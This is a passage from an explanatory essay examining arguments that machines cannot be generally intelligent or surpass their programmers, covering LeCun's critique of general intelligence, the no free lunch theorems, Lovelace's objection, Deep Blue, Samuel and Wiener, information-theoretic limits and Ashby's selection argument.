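2. People do well at the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for, and badly at many others.
3. So human intelligence is not general.
4. No other system could do well at every task either.
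5. So there is no such thing as general intelligence.

His favourite evidence about people is chess, which he says we are bad at because we cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he points out that a $30 gadget can beat us. He also mentions the mathematicians who once made a career of filling in tables of logarithms, a job computers now do much better.

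Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, extend the argument to the best human players. They say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They argue that if even Carlsen's training could not make a person good at chess, people cannot adapt to every task. They think we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

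These examples show that people are not the best at everything, but being general does not usually require it. A family doctor is a generalist even though specialists know more about the heart or the skin. Most adults can also learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and play a passable game within weeks, although our ancestors did not need chess to survive.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point on X. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he calls LeCun "just plain incorrect" and says LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he says a general system could in theory learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He compares such a system to a Turing machine,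 an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm, and says human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

The comparison does not help him much. An old laptop with unlimited extra memory could also carry out any algorithm, and nobody would call it generally intelligent, because somebody would still have to find the right algorithm. Hassabis has a better argument when he says it is remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun could answer that people designed chess to suit human minds, but people have also learned a good deal about genetics and the orbits of the planets, which nobody designed to suit us.

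Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say people can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

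The two sides disagree mainly about wording. Both accept that people can learn many things and that no finite system can learn everything. LeCun told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". The general factor that psychologists find in test scores does not settle the disagreement, because it describes how people differ from one another, while LeCun is asking how wide a range of tasks any person could learn.

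### The no free lunch theorem

LeCun argues that no system could be completely general, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. LeCun takes them to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, are each labeled 0 or 1, which gives eight possible labelings. A learner is given the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copier, guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite of B's label.

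| A (shown) | B (shown) | C (hidden) | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

If both labels shown are 1, only the last two rows remain possible. C is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other, so any guess is right in exactly one of the two. The same is true of the other pairs of labels. Each learner is therefore right in four rows out of eight, and no other rule for guessing could do better.

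Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof for any finite number of inputs and labels. With ten possible labels, for example, every learner will on average mislabel nine-tenths of the inputs it has not seen, which is no better than picking labels at random.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald show that all prediction methods have the same distribution of scores across possible histories, as well as the same average. In their example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), someone tries to predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of predicting each day from the days before. Every method gets all three days right in one history, two days in three histories,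 one day in three, and none in one.

### The assumption that all labellings are equally likely

The 50% average depends on giving every row of the table the same weight. With equal weights, a learner can't learn anything about C from the labels of A and B. Lattimore and Hutter point out that on this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

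Now suppose that the three inputs often share a label. For example, the rows 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 might have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six rows 1/12 each. The copier is right in both heavier rows and two lighter ones, or 67% of the time (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12). The contrarian is right only in the other four lighter rows, or 33% of the time. The two learners are no longer equally good because the copier's rule fits a regularity in this imaginary world.

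Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence similarly gives simple environments more weight. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simpler labellings are more likely, at least one learner can beat random guessing, although they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be small. But unequal weights do not always help. If A were usually 1 but C were still as unpredictable as a coin toss, every learner would again average 50% on C.

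Wolpert said he was not claiming that all learning algorithms are equally good in practice. He argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to justify assuming a world that suits it, since other possible worlds suit its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that weighting all possible worlds equally also needs a justification, which Wolpert has not given. Philosophers have long asked how anyone can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. But LeCun's argument is about what brains and machines can learn in the actual world, where day follows night and unsupported objects fall.

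A weaker conclusion holds without equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that any learner that relies on data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If the labels are 1, 1, 0, for example, the copier fails and the contrarian succeeds. Every such learner therefore needs some bias, a tendency to expect some patterns more than others. No bias is right for every possible world, so LeCun is correct that no learner is best at everything.

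The theorem does not show that a learner must be narrow in any ordinary sense. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and there are about 10^308 ways to label those combinations 0 or 1. Nearly all of these labellings have no pattern, so a learner could only memorise them. LeCun himself makes the related point that almost everything is random on any measure of complexity. The tiny fraction of labellings that a person or machine could learn may therefore include nearly all the ones anybody would want to learn.

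### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as the field's goal. They say that a useful definition of the goal has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the well-known definitions each fail at least one of these requirements:

- Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system could do well in every environment it covers.
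- Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. This is their objection to Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare machines with a well-educated adult, and to Chollet, who grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.
- OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

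The objection to Legg and Hutter is unconvincing, because their formula is a scale on which one agent can score higher than another without doing well in every environment. The charge of inconsistency applies mostly to the name. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their standard "adult-level AI", the charge would no longer apply, and GPT-5 would still have scored 57%. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because people who think of human intelligence as general tend to aim at imitating it, which is too limited a goal. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it does not show that machines are unable to meet the old definitions.

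They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. It does not need to have all these skills at once, as long as it can acquire them. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills and tasks. They acknowledge that this resembles Chollet's definition, but they object to calling such intelligence general and to treating human performance as the benchmark.

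Measuring adaptation avoids rewarding built-in skills, as Chollet wanted, but someone still has to choose the tasks. "Any task humans can do" is as long a list as the one they object to in OpenAI's definition, and they don't say what makes a task useful. "Speed" also needs a clearer definition. One system might learn to read X-rays in a day from a million images, and another in a week from five hundred. Which one ranks higher depends on whether speed is measured by time or by the amount of data needed.

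The paper also recommends building specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match a specialist at proteins. They allow an exception for a system with separate specialised parts that sends each problem to the right one. Its users might not notice the difference between such a system and a general intelligence.

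### Tooby's iron law of intelligence

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby thought the human mind was a collection of this kind. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge, he proposed that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". By "program" he meant a mental mechanism that evolved for a particular task, such as judging distances, reading facial expressions or avoiding infection. He called these programs "idiot savants" because each is very good in its own area and hopeless outside it.

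Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that nobody will create intelligence just by adding more transistors or artificial neurons. Intelligence grows when different programs work together, so that one compensates for another's weaknesses. The system then needs a way to decide which program to use, which can be difficult. Tooby recalled being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his fear of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

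His law resembles the part of the no free lunch result that still holds. The copier's rule makes it good at one kind of pattern and bad at the opposite kind. But his law seems too strong as a general law about abilities. Learning to read does not make a child worse at arithmetic, and it helps with most other school subjects.

Language models also pose a difficulty for the claim that there is no master algorithm. Developers use much the same procedure to train one model to translate, write programs and answer questions about history. Tooby's defenders could reply that the procedure creates specialised mechanisms inside the model, and the two processes that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined to add numbers are some evidence for this. But in that case a general training procedure can produce specialised mechanisms, whereas Tooby's talk of engineering might suggest that someone has to design each one.

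Tooby still thought machines could be intelligent. He began his essay by saying that he was a machine that thinks, and he expected engineers to build new kinds of intelligence that would notice relationships people had missed. In his view, evolution had tried only a tiny part of what is possible.

### The same limits for people and machines

LeCun and Tooby base their arguments on limits that brains share with computers, so if the arguments show that machines cannot have general intelligence, they show the same about people. Concluding that machines are less intelligent than people requires a further premise about how the two differ.

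LeCun thinks current systems are far behind people and animals in understanding the physical world and in planning. He bases this on how language models work, which is separate from the argument about generality. He also told Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

The no free lunch theorem also doesn't support the claim that machines can't be smarter than their programmers. If all labellings are equally likely, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, so a programmer does no better than the program or random guessing. If some labellings are more likely than others, one learner can do better than another, but the theorem doesn't show that the programmer would be the better one. We would have to compare what each can learn.

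A machine does not need general intelligence to surpass its makers. It could be better than them at ten thousand tasks, including everything people do for a living, and still be unable to learn most of the patternless labellings, which its makers could not learn either. LeCun would be right to say that its intelligence was not completely general, even though it surpassed theirs on every one of those tasks.

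## Can a computer do only what it is told?

The oldest argument that no machine could surpass its makers is about a century older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that would have used wheels and punched cards. He never completed it. Turing estimated that it would have calculated faster than a person, but about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer on which he ran his own programs.

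In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, with long notes. In one note she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." It could follow an analysis but could not anticipate any new truths, so its use was to help people apply what they already knew. She also warned against undervaluing the engine, because she thought people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it when they find out they were wrong.

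Halpern regards Lovelace's comment as the definitive statement of what computers can be. He takes it to mean that a computer can do only what we know how to order it to do, which is the familiar objection to AI, but also that it can do anything we know how to order. He uses the second claim to explain why computers keep doing things that look like thinking. Whenever somebody works out a new algorithm, computers can do another task, and people credit the machine with progress that programmers made.

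Halpern complains that Turing never refuted Lovelace. Turing pointed out in a footnote that her statement does not contain the word "only", as if she might have left room for originality. Halpern calls this "shabby", because Turing paraphrased her elsewhere with the "only" included. Halpern is right about the footnote, since Lovelace had just said that the engine could not originate anything.

But Turing also had a better answer. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's evidence came from the machines of her day and gave her no reason to think that they could originate anything. But the Analytical Engine, he pointed out, was a universal machine. With enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could mimic any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have too, whether or not Lovelace could have known it. Her remark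 therefore can't settle the matter for programs that nobody had yet written, though Turing's argument doesn't prove that a computer has ever originated anything.

### Four meanings of "told"

Lovelace did not discuss whether a machine could be smarter than its programmers, but some people use her remark to show that it couldn't. They usually argue as follows.

1. A computer does only what its program tells it to do.
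2. Programmers wrote the program.
3. So a computer does only what its programmers knew how to do.
4. So a computer cannot be smarter than its programmers.

The third line is about what programmers know how to do, but Lovelace wrote about what we know how to order the engine to perform. Someone can know how to order a task done without knowing how to do it. For example, a visitor to Tokyo can tell a taxi driver to take her to an address she could never find by herself.

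The word "told" makes the change hard to notice, because people who say that a computer does only what it is told may mean any of four things:

- The program determines every step.
- The programmers foresaw the result.
- The programmers understood the method.
- The programmers could have done the task unaided.

The first line of the argument is true if "told" has the first of these meanings. The conclusion needs something like the last, because if programmers could do everything their program does, it could surpass them only in speed. A very short program shows how much the meanings differ. These ten lines find prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves.

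1. Set p to 3.
2. Set M to 2^p − 1.
3. Set s to 4.
4. Set the counter to p − 2.
5. Replace s with the remainder from dividing s² − 2 by M.
6. Subtract 1 from the counter.
7. If the counter is above 0, go back to line 5.
8. If s is 0, print M.
9. Add 2 to p.
10. Go back to line 2.

At the start p is 3, so M is 7. The program squares 4 and subtracts 2 to get 14, which is divisible by 7, so it prints 7. It then prints 31 and 127, skips 511 and 2,047, and prints 8,191. On an ordinary laptop, it reaches 2^521 − 1, a prime with 157 digits, in less than a second.

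The program determines every step here. The programmer can foresee that every number it prints will be prime, but not which values of p will yield one. In 1952, the mathematician R. M. Robinson ran a program based on the same test, and it found that 2^521 − 1 is prime, which nobody had known.

Not every programmer understands the method they are programming. The test is named after the mathematicians Édouard Lucas and Derrick Lehmer, but someone could copy its ten lines from a book without being able to prove that they work. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, makes a similar point with a method for finding square roots. The program starts with a guess of 1, divides the original number by the guess, and averages the guess and the result to get its next guess. It repeats these steps until the square of the guess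 is close enough to the original number. Each line is clear, but it takes mathematical analysis to show that the guesses will ever be good enough for the program to stop.

Minsky's listing also happens to show that what you tell a computer can differ from what you mean. Its last line prints V, the remaining error, when he presumably wanted R, the root. Given the number 2, the program would reach 1.4142 and then print −0.000006.

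A patient person could follow the ten lines with only a pencil, but checking 2^521 − 1 would take 519 squarings of numbers up to 157 digits long. Each squaring takes nearly 25,000 single-digit multiplications, so all 519 would take nearly 13 million. At one a second for eight hours a day, the multiplications would take well over a year, and the person would still have to do all the divisions.

### Deep Blue and its authors

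Deep Blue is a harder case for Robert Marks and Chris Gousmett than the prime program, which is arguably only fast, and they already grant that computers are faster at arithmetic. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. The IBM team understood its method very well, because they had designed the search and the formula for scoring positions with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

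Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played those moves against Kasparov themselves. To predict a move, they would have had to carry out its search themselves, and Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. In three minutes, a typical time for one move, it examined more than 18 billion. A person checking one position a second, day and night, would need more than 570 years to check that many.

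| What "told" might mean | Prime program | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| The program determines every step | Yes | Yes, apart from small effects of timing among its processors |
| The programmers foresaw the result | Only that it would be prime | Only that the moves would be legal and probably good |
| The programmers understood the method | If they knew the proof | Yes |
| The programmers could have done it unaided | Only in principle | Only in principle |

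The argument's mistake is therefore in the step from its second line to its third. Deep Blue's programmers knew how to specify a search for good moves, and the search found moves they did not know how to find. The words "in principle" in the table don't fix this mistake. If being able to carry out a program by hand over several centuries made someone as good at chess as the program, everyone who can follow instructions would be a world-class player.

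Programmers can write such programs because they often know how to recognise a solution without knowing how to find one. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a computer can "in a sense" do only what it is told, but says people can program a machine to search for an answer even when they don't know exactly how to solve the problem. Turing gives the small example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer who doesn't know the answer can write a program that tries every number in that range, and it will print 81.

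Trying every possibility is hopeless for harder problems. Minsky puts the number of move choices in a complete search of chess at about 10^120, too many for a computer built from every particle in our galaxy. A practical program therefore needs methods for skipping most of the possibilities, and people supply many of these methods. Deep Blue's scoring formula contained a great deal of human knowledge about chess, and its developers deserve credit for it. But that knowledge was not enough for them to beat Kasparov without the machine.

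Halpern also objects that Deep Blue "does not play chess at all". People developed the game over centuries to test human abilities such as concentration, memory and the stamina to sit still for hours. It also tests whether a player can recognise that a position resembles earlier ones. Deep Blue got round all this by analysing each position afresh at great speed. This is a fair reason to deny that Deep Blue thought about chess as Kasparov did, but it does not help the argument about programmers, because Deep Blue followed the same rules as Kasparov and won the match. If Halpern's point is that beating Kasparov took no intelligence, he is relying on the intelligence claim, and the fact that people wrote the program adds nothing to it.

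In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) describe a similar gap between AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, and its programmers. None of the programmers could hope to beat AlphaGo, or even Lee Sedol, the master it defeated. Maguire and colleagues still doubt that machines could surpass people in general intelligence, which they consider too vague to be worth debating. They would rather ask how useful machines can be for particular tasks.

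### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that computers can obviously do only what their programs make them do, but said this supports none of the conclusions people usually draw from it.

In Simon's view, people can think, learn and create because of a kind of program they are born with and the changes that experience makes to it. If a computer ever does these things, it will also be because of its program. Such a program would make the computer's actions depend on the task, check whether they were getting closer to the goal, and change its own methods after a failure.

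Halpern would reject the comparison, because he doesn't think a mind is anything like a program. But Simon's main point doesn't depend on it. Deep Blue did only what its program made it do, and it was better at chess than its programmers, so a machine can be limited to following its program and still outperform the people who wrote it. Raphael (1977) likewise accepts that Lovelace's argument is true "in a certain literal sense" but denies that it is a real restriction.

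The argument also assumes that one person told the program what to do. Minsky describes large programs that several people extend over time, each adding instructions to deal with whatever has just gone wrong. The program may improve even though nobody understands all of it, and its programmers begin to hope for a result instead of knowing what will happen. He objects to saying that a program does only what its programmer told it because "There isn't any one programmer." A defender could instead claim that no program can be smarter than all of its programmers put together. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, is a counterexample to that version too, unless its programmers could have beaten him by working together.

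### Surprise and unseen consequences

Turing discussed two variations on Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow from something a teacher told them. The second, which he thought better, is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often. For example, he would assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget that he had only assumed it, and be astonished by the result of his experiment.

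Turing expected critics to say that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserves no credit for them. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves credit. His surprise about the voltage came from his own carelessness, and a fuse could have surprised him in the same way.

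Halpern attacks the use of surprise more directly. He imagines a magician who leads an elephant behind a curtain and surprises the audience by making it disappear. If the magician opened the curtain and the elephant was still there, that would surprise the audience too. If it then vanished while they were laughing at him, they would be surprised again. Opposite events can both be surprising, so the audience's surprise shows what they expected and very little about the elephant.

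Halpern is right that surprise is not evidence of thought. But Turing had another reply, which does not depend on anyone's feelings. He said that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. If the assumption were true, anyone who accepted Euclid's axioms would know Pythagoras's theorem without needing a proof. Someone who works out an unknown consequence of known facts has learned something, and Turing thought the mistake leads people to see no value in such work.

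This is a good answer to Lovelace's remark that the engine could only help people use what they already knew. In one sense, everything about chess follows from rules that fit on a page, but a player who knows the rules may still not know how to beat Kasparov. Similarly, the ten lines of the prime program determine everything it will print, but a person can memorize them without knowing a single prime above 100.

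Minsky gives an example in which a programmer wrote all the rules but could not list their consequences. In 1964 Bertram Raphael finished a program that answered questions about what people had typed into it. It had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". When a user typed that a chain is part of a bicycle and then that a power saw has a chain, the program treated the chain as part of the saw. After the user added that John owns a chain, the program had examples of both meanings, so when the user typed that a cuckoo clock has a chain, it asked the user to rephrase. Raphael had written the rule for weighing such evidence, but each decision depended on everything that users had typed before. Minsky compares such a rule to a small court of law. He says that when a program has many of these courts and they can call on one another for help, the programmer has only a sketchy idea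 of when each will act.

Turing described an even less predictable program of his own. It used only 1,000 units of the Manchester computer's storage, and when someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Maguire and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. No finite number of questions can establish that a sealed box follows a certain rule, because another box could give the same answers to all of them and break the rule on a question that wasn't asked.

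These results concern people who can see only the answers. Turing had the program and could have worked out any reply by following it. It is therefore easy to make a machine that outsiders cannot predict, and this unpredictability is no sign of intelligence, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. Deep Blue's moves are more impressive because they were both hard to predict and good.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

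The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and cited checkers (draughts) programs that had learned to beat the people who programmed them. People who had played against them, he said, found originality in the programs' tactics and even in how they weighted different parts of their strategy.

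Wiener's main concern was control. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine works much faster than its owner can think, so the understanding may come too late to be of use, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop the car. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. Its owner might go bankrupt from the cost of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

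Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* that September. He had reported the year before that his own checkers program could learn to play better than he did. Yet Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagreed, he said, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

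Samuel wrote this even though his program outplayed him, and he and Wiener could accept the same facts about the program. Samuel wrote the learning procedure, and every change in the program's play followed from that procedure and the games it played, so in that sense nothing came out that he had not put in. But he had not put in the best weights for the scoring formula, because he did not know them, and he could not have played as well as the finished program. It transcended his limitations in that way. Samuel was writing about what determines each step, and Wiener about what designers can foresee and do. Samuel's phrase suggests more than he needed to claim, because a reader could easily take it to mean that the program's skill at checkers had been his own.

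The bottle factory also fits both accounts. As Samuel would insist, its machinery has no wishes of its own and carries out an intention that somebody specified in advance. It also ruins its owner, because that intention was not what the owner really wanted. On Samuel's view, whoever specified the intention is to blame for the bottles, but knowing this gives the owner no way to notice the mistake in time.

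Samuel and Wiener did disagree about how worried people should be. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later commentary on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) calls Wiener's late views on automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and says his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also points out that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when he thought that machines were far less complex than people and that their dangers came from our own stupidities and shortcomings. Both men accepted that a machine carries out its program, but that fact supports neither Samuel's confidence nor Wiener's alarm.

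The choice Samuel offers, between magic and a mechanical human will, is also less awkward for his opponents than he supposed. Many philosophers believe that human actions have physical causes and that people are nevertheless intelligent and sometimes know more than their teachers. They can say the same of a machine without believing in magic. If people have a kind of freedom that physical causes rule out, Samuel's argument may show that a machine has no free will, but whether it has free will is a separate question from how well it plays checkers.

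### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a test in a 2001 paper, *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They thought that a program could get through Turing's imitation game with tricks, and that a machine should have to originate something. An artificial system passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

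- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output is not the result of a hardware fault, and the system can repeat the process that led to it.
- The designers, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. It fails the test because they could explain how it put each story together. Deep Blue seems to fail as well, since its developers could explain any move by its search and scoring formula.

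The test does exclude the case that worries people most, in which programmers simply store a story for the machine to print, because they could explain exactly where the story came from. But the test's difficulty depends on what counts as an explanation. If it is enough to say that the computer followed its instructions using certain stored numbers, designers can explain anything that any program does, and no machine can ever pass. If designers must explain, in terms they can understand, why the program produced this output and not another, today's language models may pass every day. When Anthropic's researchers traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, they usually fell short of such an explanation.

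On that stricter reading, a model could pass with a bad story, because the three conditions do not require the output to be good. Careless programming also normally produces a machine we don't understand, because, as Turing remarked, most of the programs we could put into a computer would make it do things that we can't make sense of or that look completely random.

The test also makes originality depend on the state of research. If a model writes a striking melody that nobody can explain, and a researcher works out five years later how it did so, the melody is original by this test for only those five years, even though it hasn't changed. This is another example of the AI effect, which Halpern sums up in a law: "Any sufficiently explained magic is indistinguishable from technology." Schubert would also stop being original if neuroscientists explained how he wrote his songs.

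Whether an output is original seems to depend more on where it came from and how good it is than on whether anyone can explain it. One could test this by comparing the output with the code and data the programmers supplied, and judging it by the standards of its field. By that measure, some of Deep Blue's moves could count as original, even though its programmers understood exactly how it chose them.

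## Can a machine contain more than its makers put in?

Deep Blue's programmers did not know the moves that beat Kasparov. A defender of the programmer claim can reply that the moves were already in the program, because the program determined every one of them. Samuel suggested the same idea when he remarked that nothing comes out which has not been put in. The strongest form of the argument uses information theory, the mathematics of measuring information.

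1. A trained system is the output of a program that ran on some input.
2. A program's output contains no more information than the program and its input together.
3. The programmers supplied the program and the input.
4. So the system contains no more information than its programmers supplied.
5. A system can be more intelligent than its programmers only if it contains more information than they supplied.
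6. So no system is more intelligent than its programmers.

The second line relies on two theorems that nobody disputes. The third and fifth lines are much more doubtful.

### Two theorems about information

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state both theorems and then dispute what people infer from them. One is the data-processing inequality, which belongs to the theory of information that Claude Shannon founded in 1948:

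I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

- W is what we want to know about, such as the number on a car's plate.
- X is the data we have about it, such as a blurred photograph.
- Y is anything we produce from X without looking at W again, such as a sharpened copy of the photograph.
- I(X; W) is the mutual information between X and W, the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about W. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

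Suppose W is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen at random, so that three bits identify it. If we know only X, the fact that W is above 4, we have one bit of information about W. No calculation on X can give us more, so we can't work out whether W is 5 or 8.

The other theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints something:

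K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

- x is the input.
- f is the program that processes it.
- f(x) is the output.
- c is a constant that covers the instructions for joining the parts together. It depends on the programming language but not on x or f.

The proof is that a program that produces x and then applies f to it will print f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than that one. If x takes 500 bits, f takes 2,000 and the joining instructions take 50, the output has a K of at most 2,550, however long it is. For example, a few lines of code can print the first billion digits of pi, so those digits have a very low K.

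Shannon's measure applies only to things that could have turned out differently. Whether White can force a win at chess has a single fixed answer, so learning that answer would count as zero bits of information, even though nobody knows it.

### The chess rulebook

A programmer can write the rules of chess and an exhaustive search in a few pages of code. The search would follow every legal line of play to the end of the game, then work backwards by the minimax method to find the best move. It would eventually finish, because the rules end overlong games in a draw. The code therefore specifies perfect play in every position. A complete list of perfect moves has a K hardly greater than the length of the code, so by this measure the rulebook already "contains" perfect chess.

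Yet nobody can play perfectly, with or without the program. By Minsky's figure of 10^120 move choices, a computer a trillion times as fast as Deep Blue would need about 10^100 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A program that stored the positions it had already analysed would avoid much repeated work, but it would still have more than 10^40 positions to analyse.

| Program | Length | Time for a move | Play |
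|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first legal move in alphabetical order | Short | Almost none | Terrible |
| Searches every line to the end | Short | Far longer than the age of the universe | Perfect |
| Deep Blue | Much longer | About three minutes | Beat the world champion |

The two short programs are almost the same length, but one would lose to a beginner and the other would never lose a game it could have drawn. A long enough string of random letters has a higher K than all three programs and can't play at all. Description length therefore does not track skill, and the fifth line of the argument is false. Deep Blue only needed to make better use of the rules in the time available, not to contain more information than its programmers had.

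Wiener contrasted noughts and crosses, which has a complete theory, with chess and draughts, which he thought were interesting because they lacked one. In 2007, after computer calculations that had begun 18 years earlier, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw. Measured by description length, the rules of draughts had contained this result for centuries, but no player could be sure of it until someone did the calculations.

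### Ashby's mechanical chess player

A February 1950 article, republished by Scientific American as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), accepted that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", but added that an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. However, a machine might win simply by calculating faster. In a 1952 paper, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, set brute calculation aside and asked whether a mechanical chess player could "outplay" its designer.

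Ashby's question was really about design. Roger Conant, who edited his writings, explains in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* that the traditional argument from design for the existence of God relies on the premise that nothing can show more design than its designer put in. Ashby argued that a machine could, in three steps:

1. A random source varies how the machine plays. The designer does not choose the variations and might never have thought of some of them.
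2. The machine plays games and keeps the variations that lead to wins. The designer has told it to select by results but has not told it which variations will succeed.
3. The results give the machine information about good play that the designer never had. After enough games, it can play better than the designer could have taught it to.

Conant concludes that the machine's true designer is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information.

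The random source supplies no knowledge of chess. In his 1956 essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which Conant's chapter reprints, Ashby notes that a doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. This would not make the child a mathematician, because the child would just as readily write that the sum is 2. The equation can be coded in 73 binary digits, and Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence more than 100,000 times a second. In his view, generating ideas is easy, and intelligence consists in selecting the right ones.

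Ashby considers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He replies that a medieval engineer might have made the same argument about strength, since no system of levers gives out more work than somebody puts in. Yet a stoker can keep all the wheels in a factory turning by shovelling coal. The stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal, and a designer can do something similar with selection.

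His example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit of selection. The man's secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which takes 15.6 bits, because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. The man's one-bit choice has therefore controlled a further 15.6 bits of selection.

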